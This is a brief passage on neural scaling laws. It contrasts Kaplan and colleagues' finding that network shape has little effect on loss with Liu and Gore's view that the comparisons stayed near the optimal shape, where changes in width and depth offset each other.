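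Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape has little effect on its loss, which seems to favour the quantization model. Liu and Gore suggest that those comparisons may have stayed near the best shape, where the effects of moderate changes in width and depth nearly cancel out.
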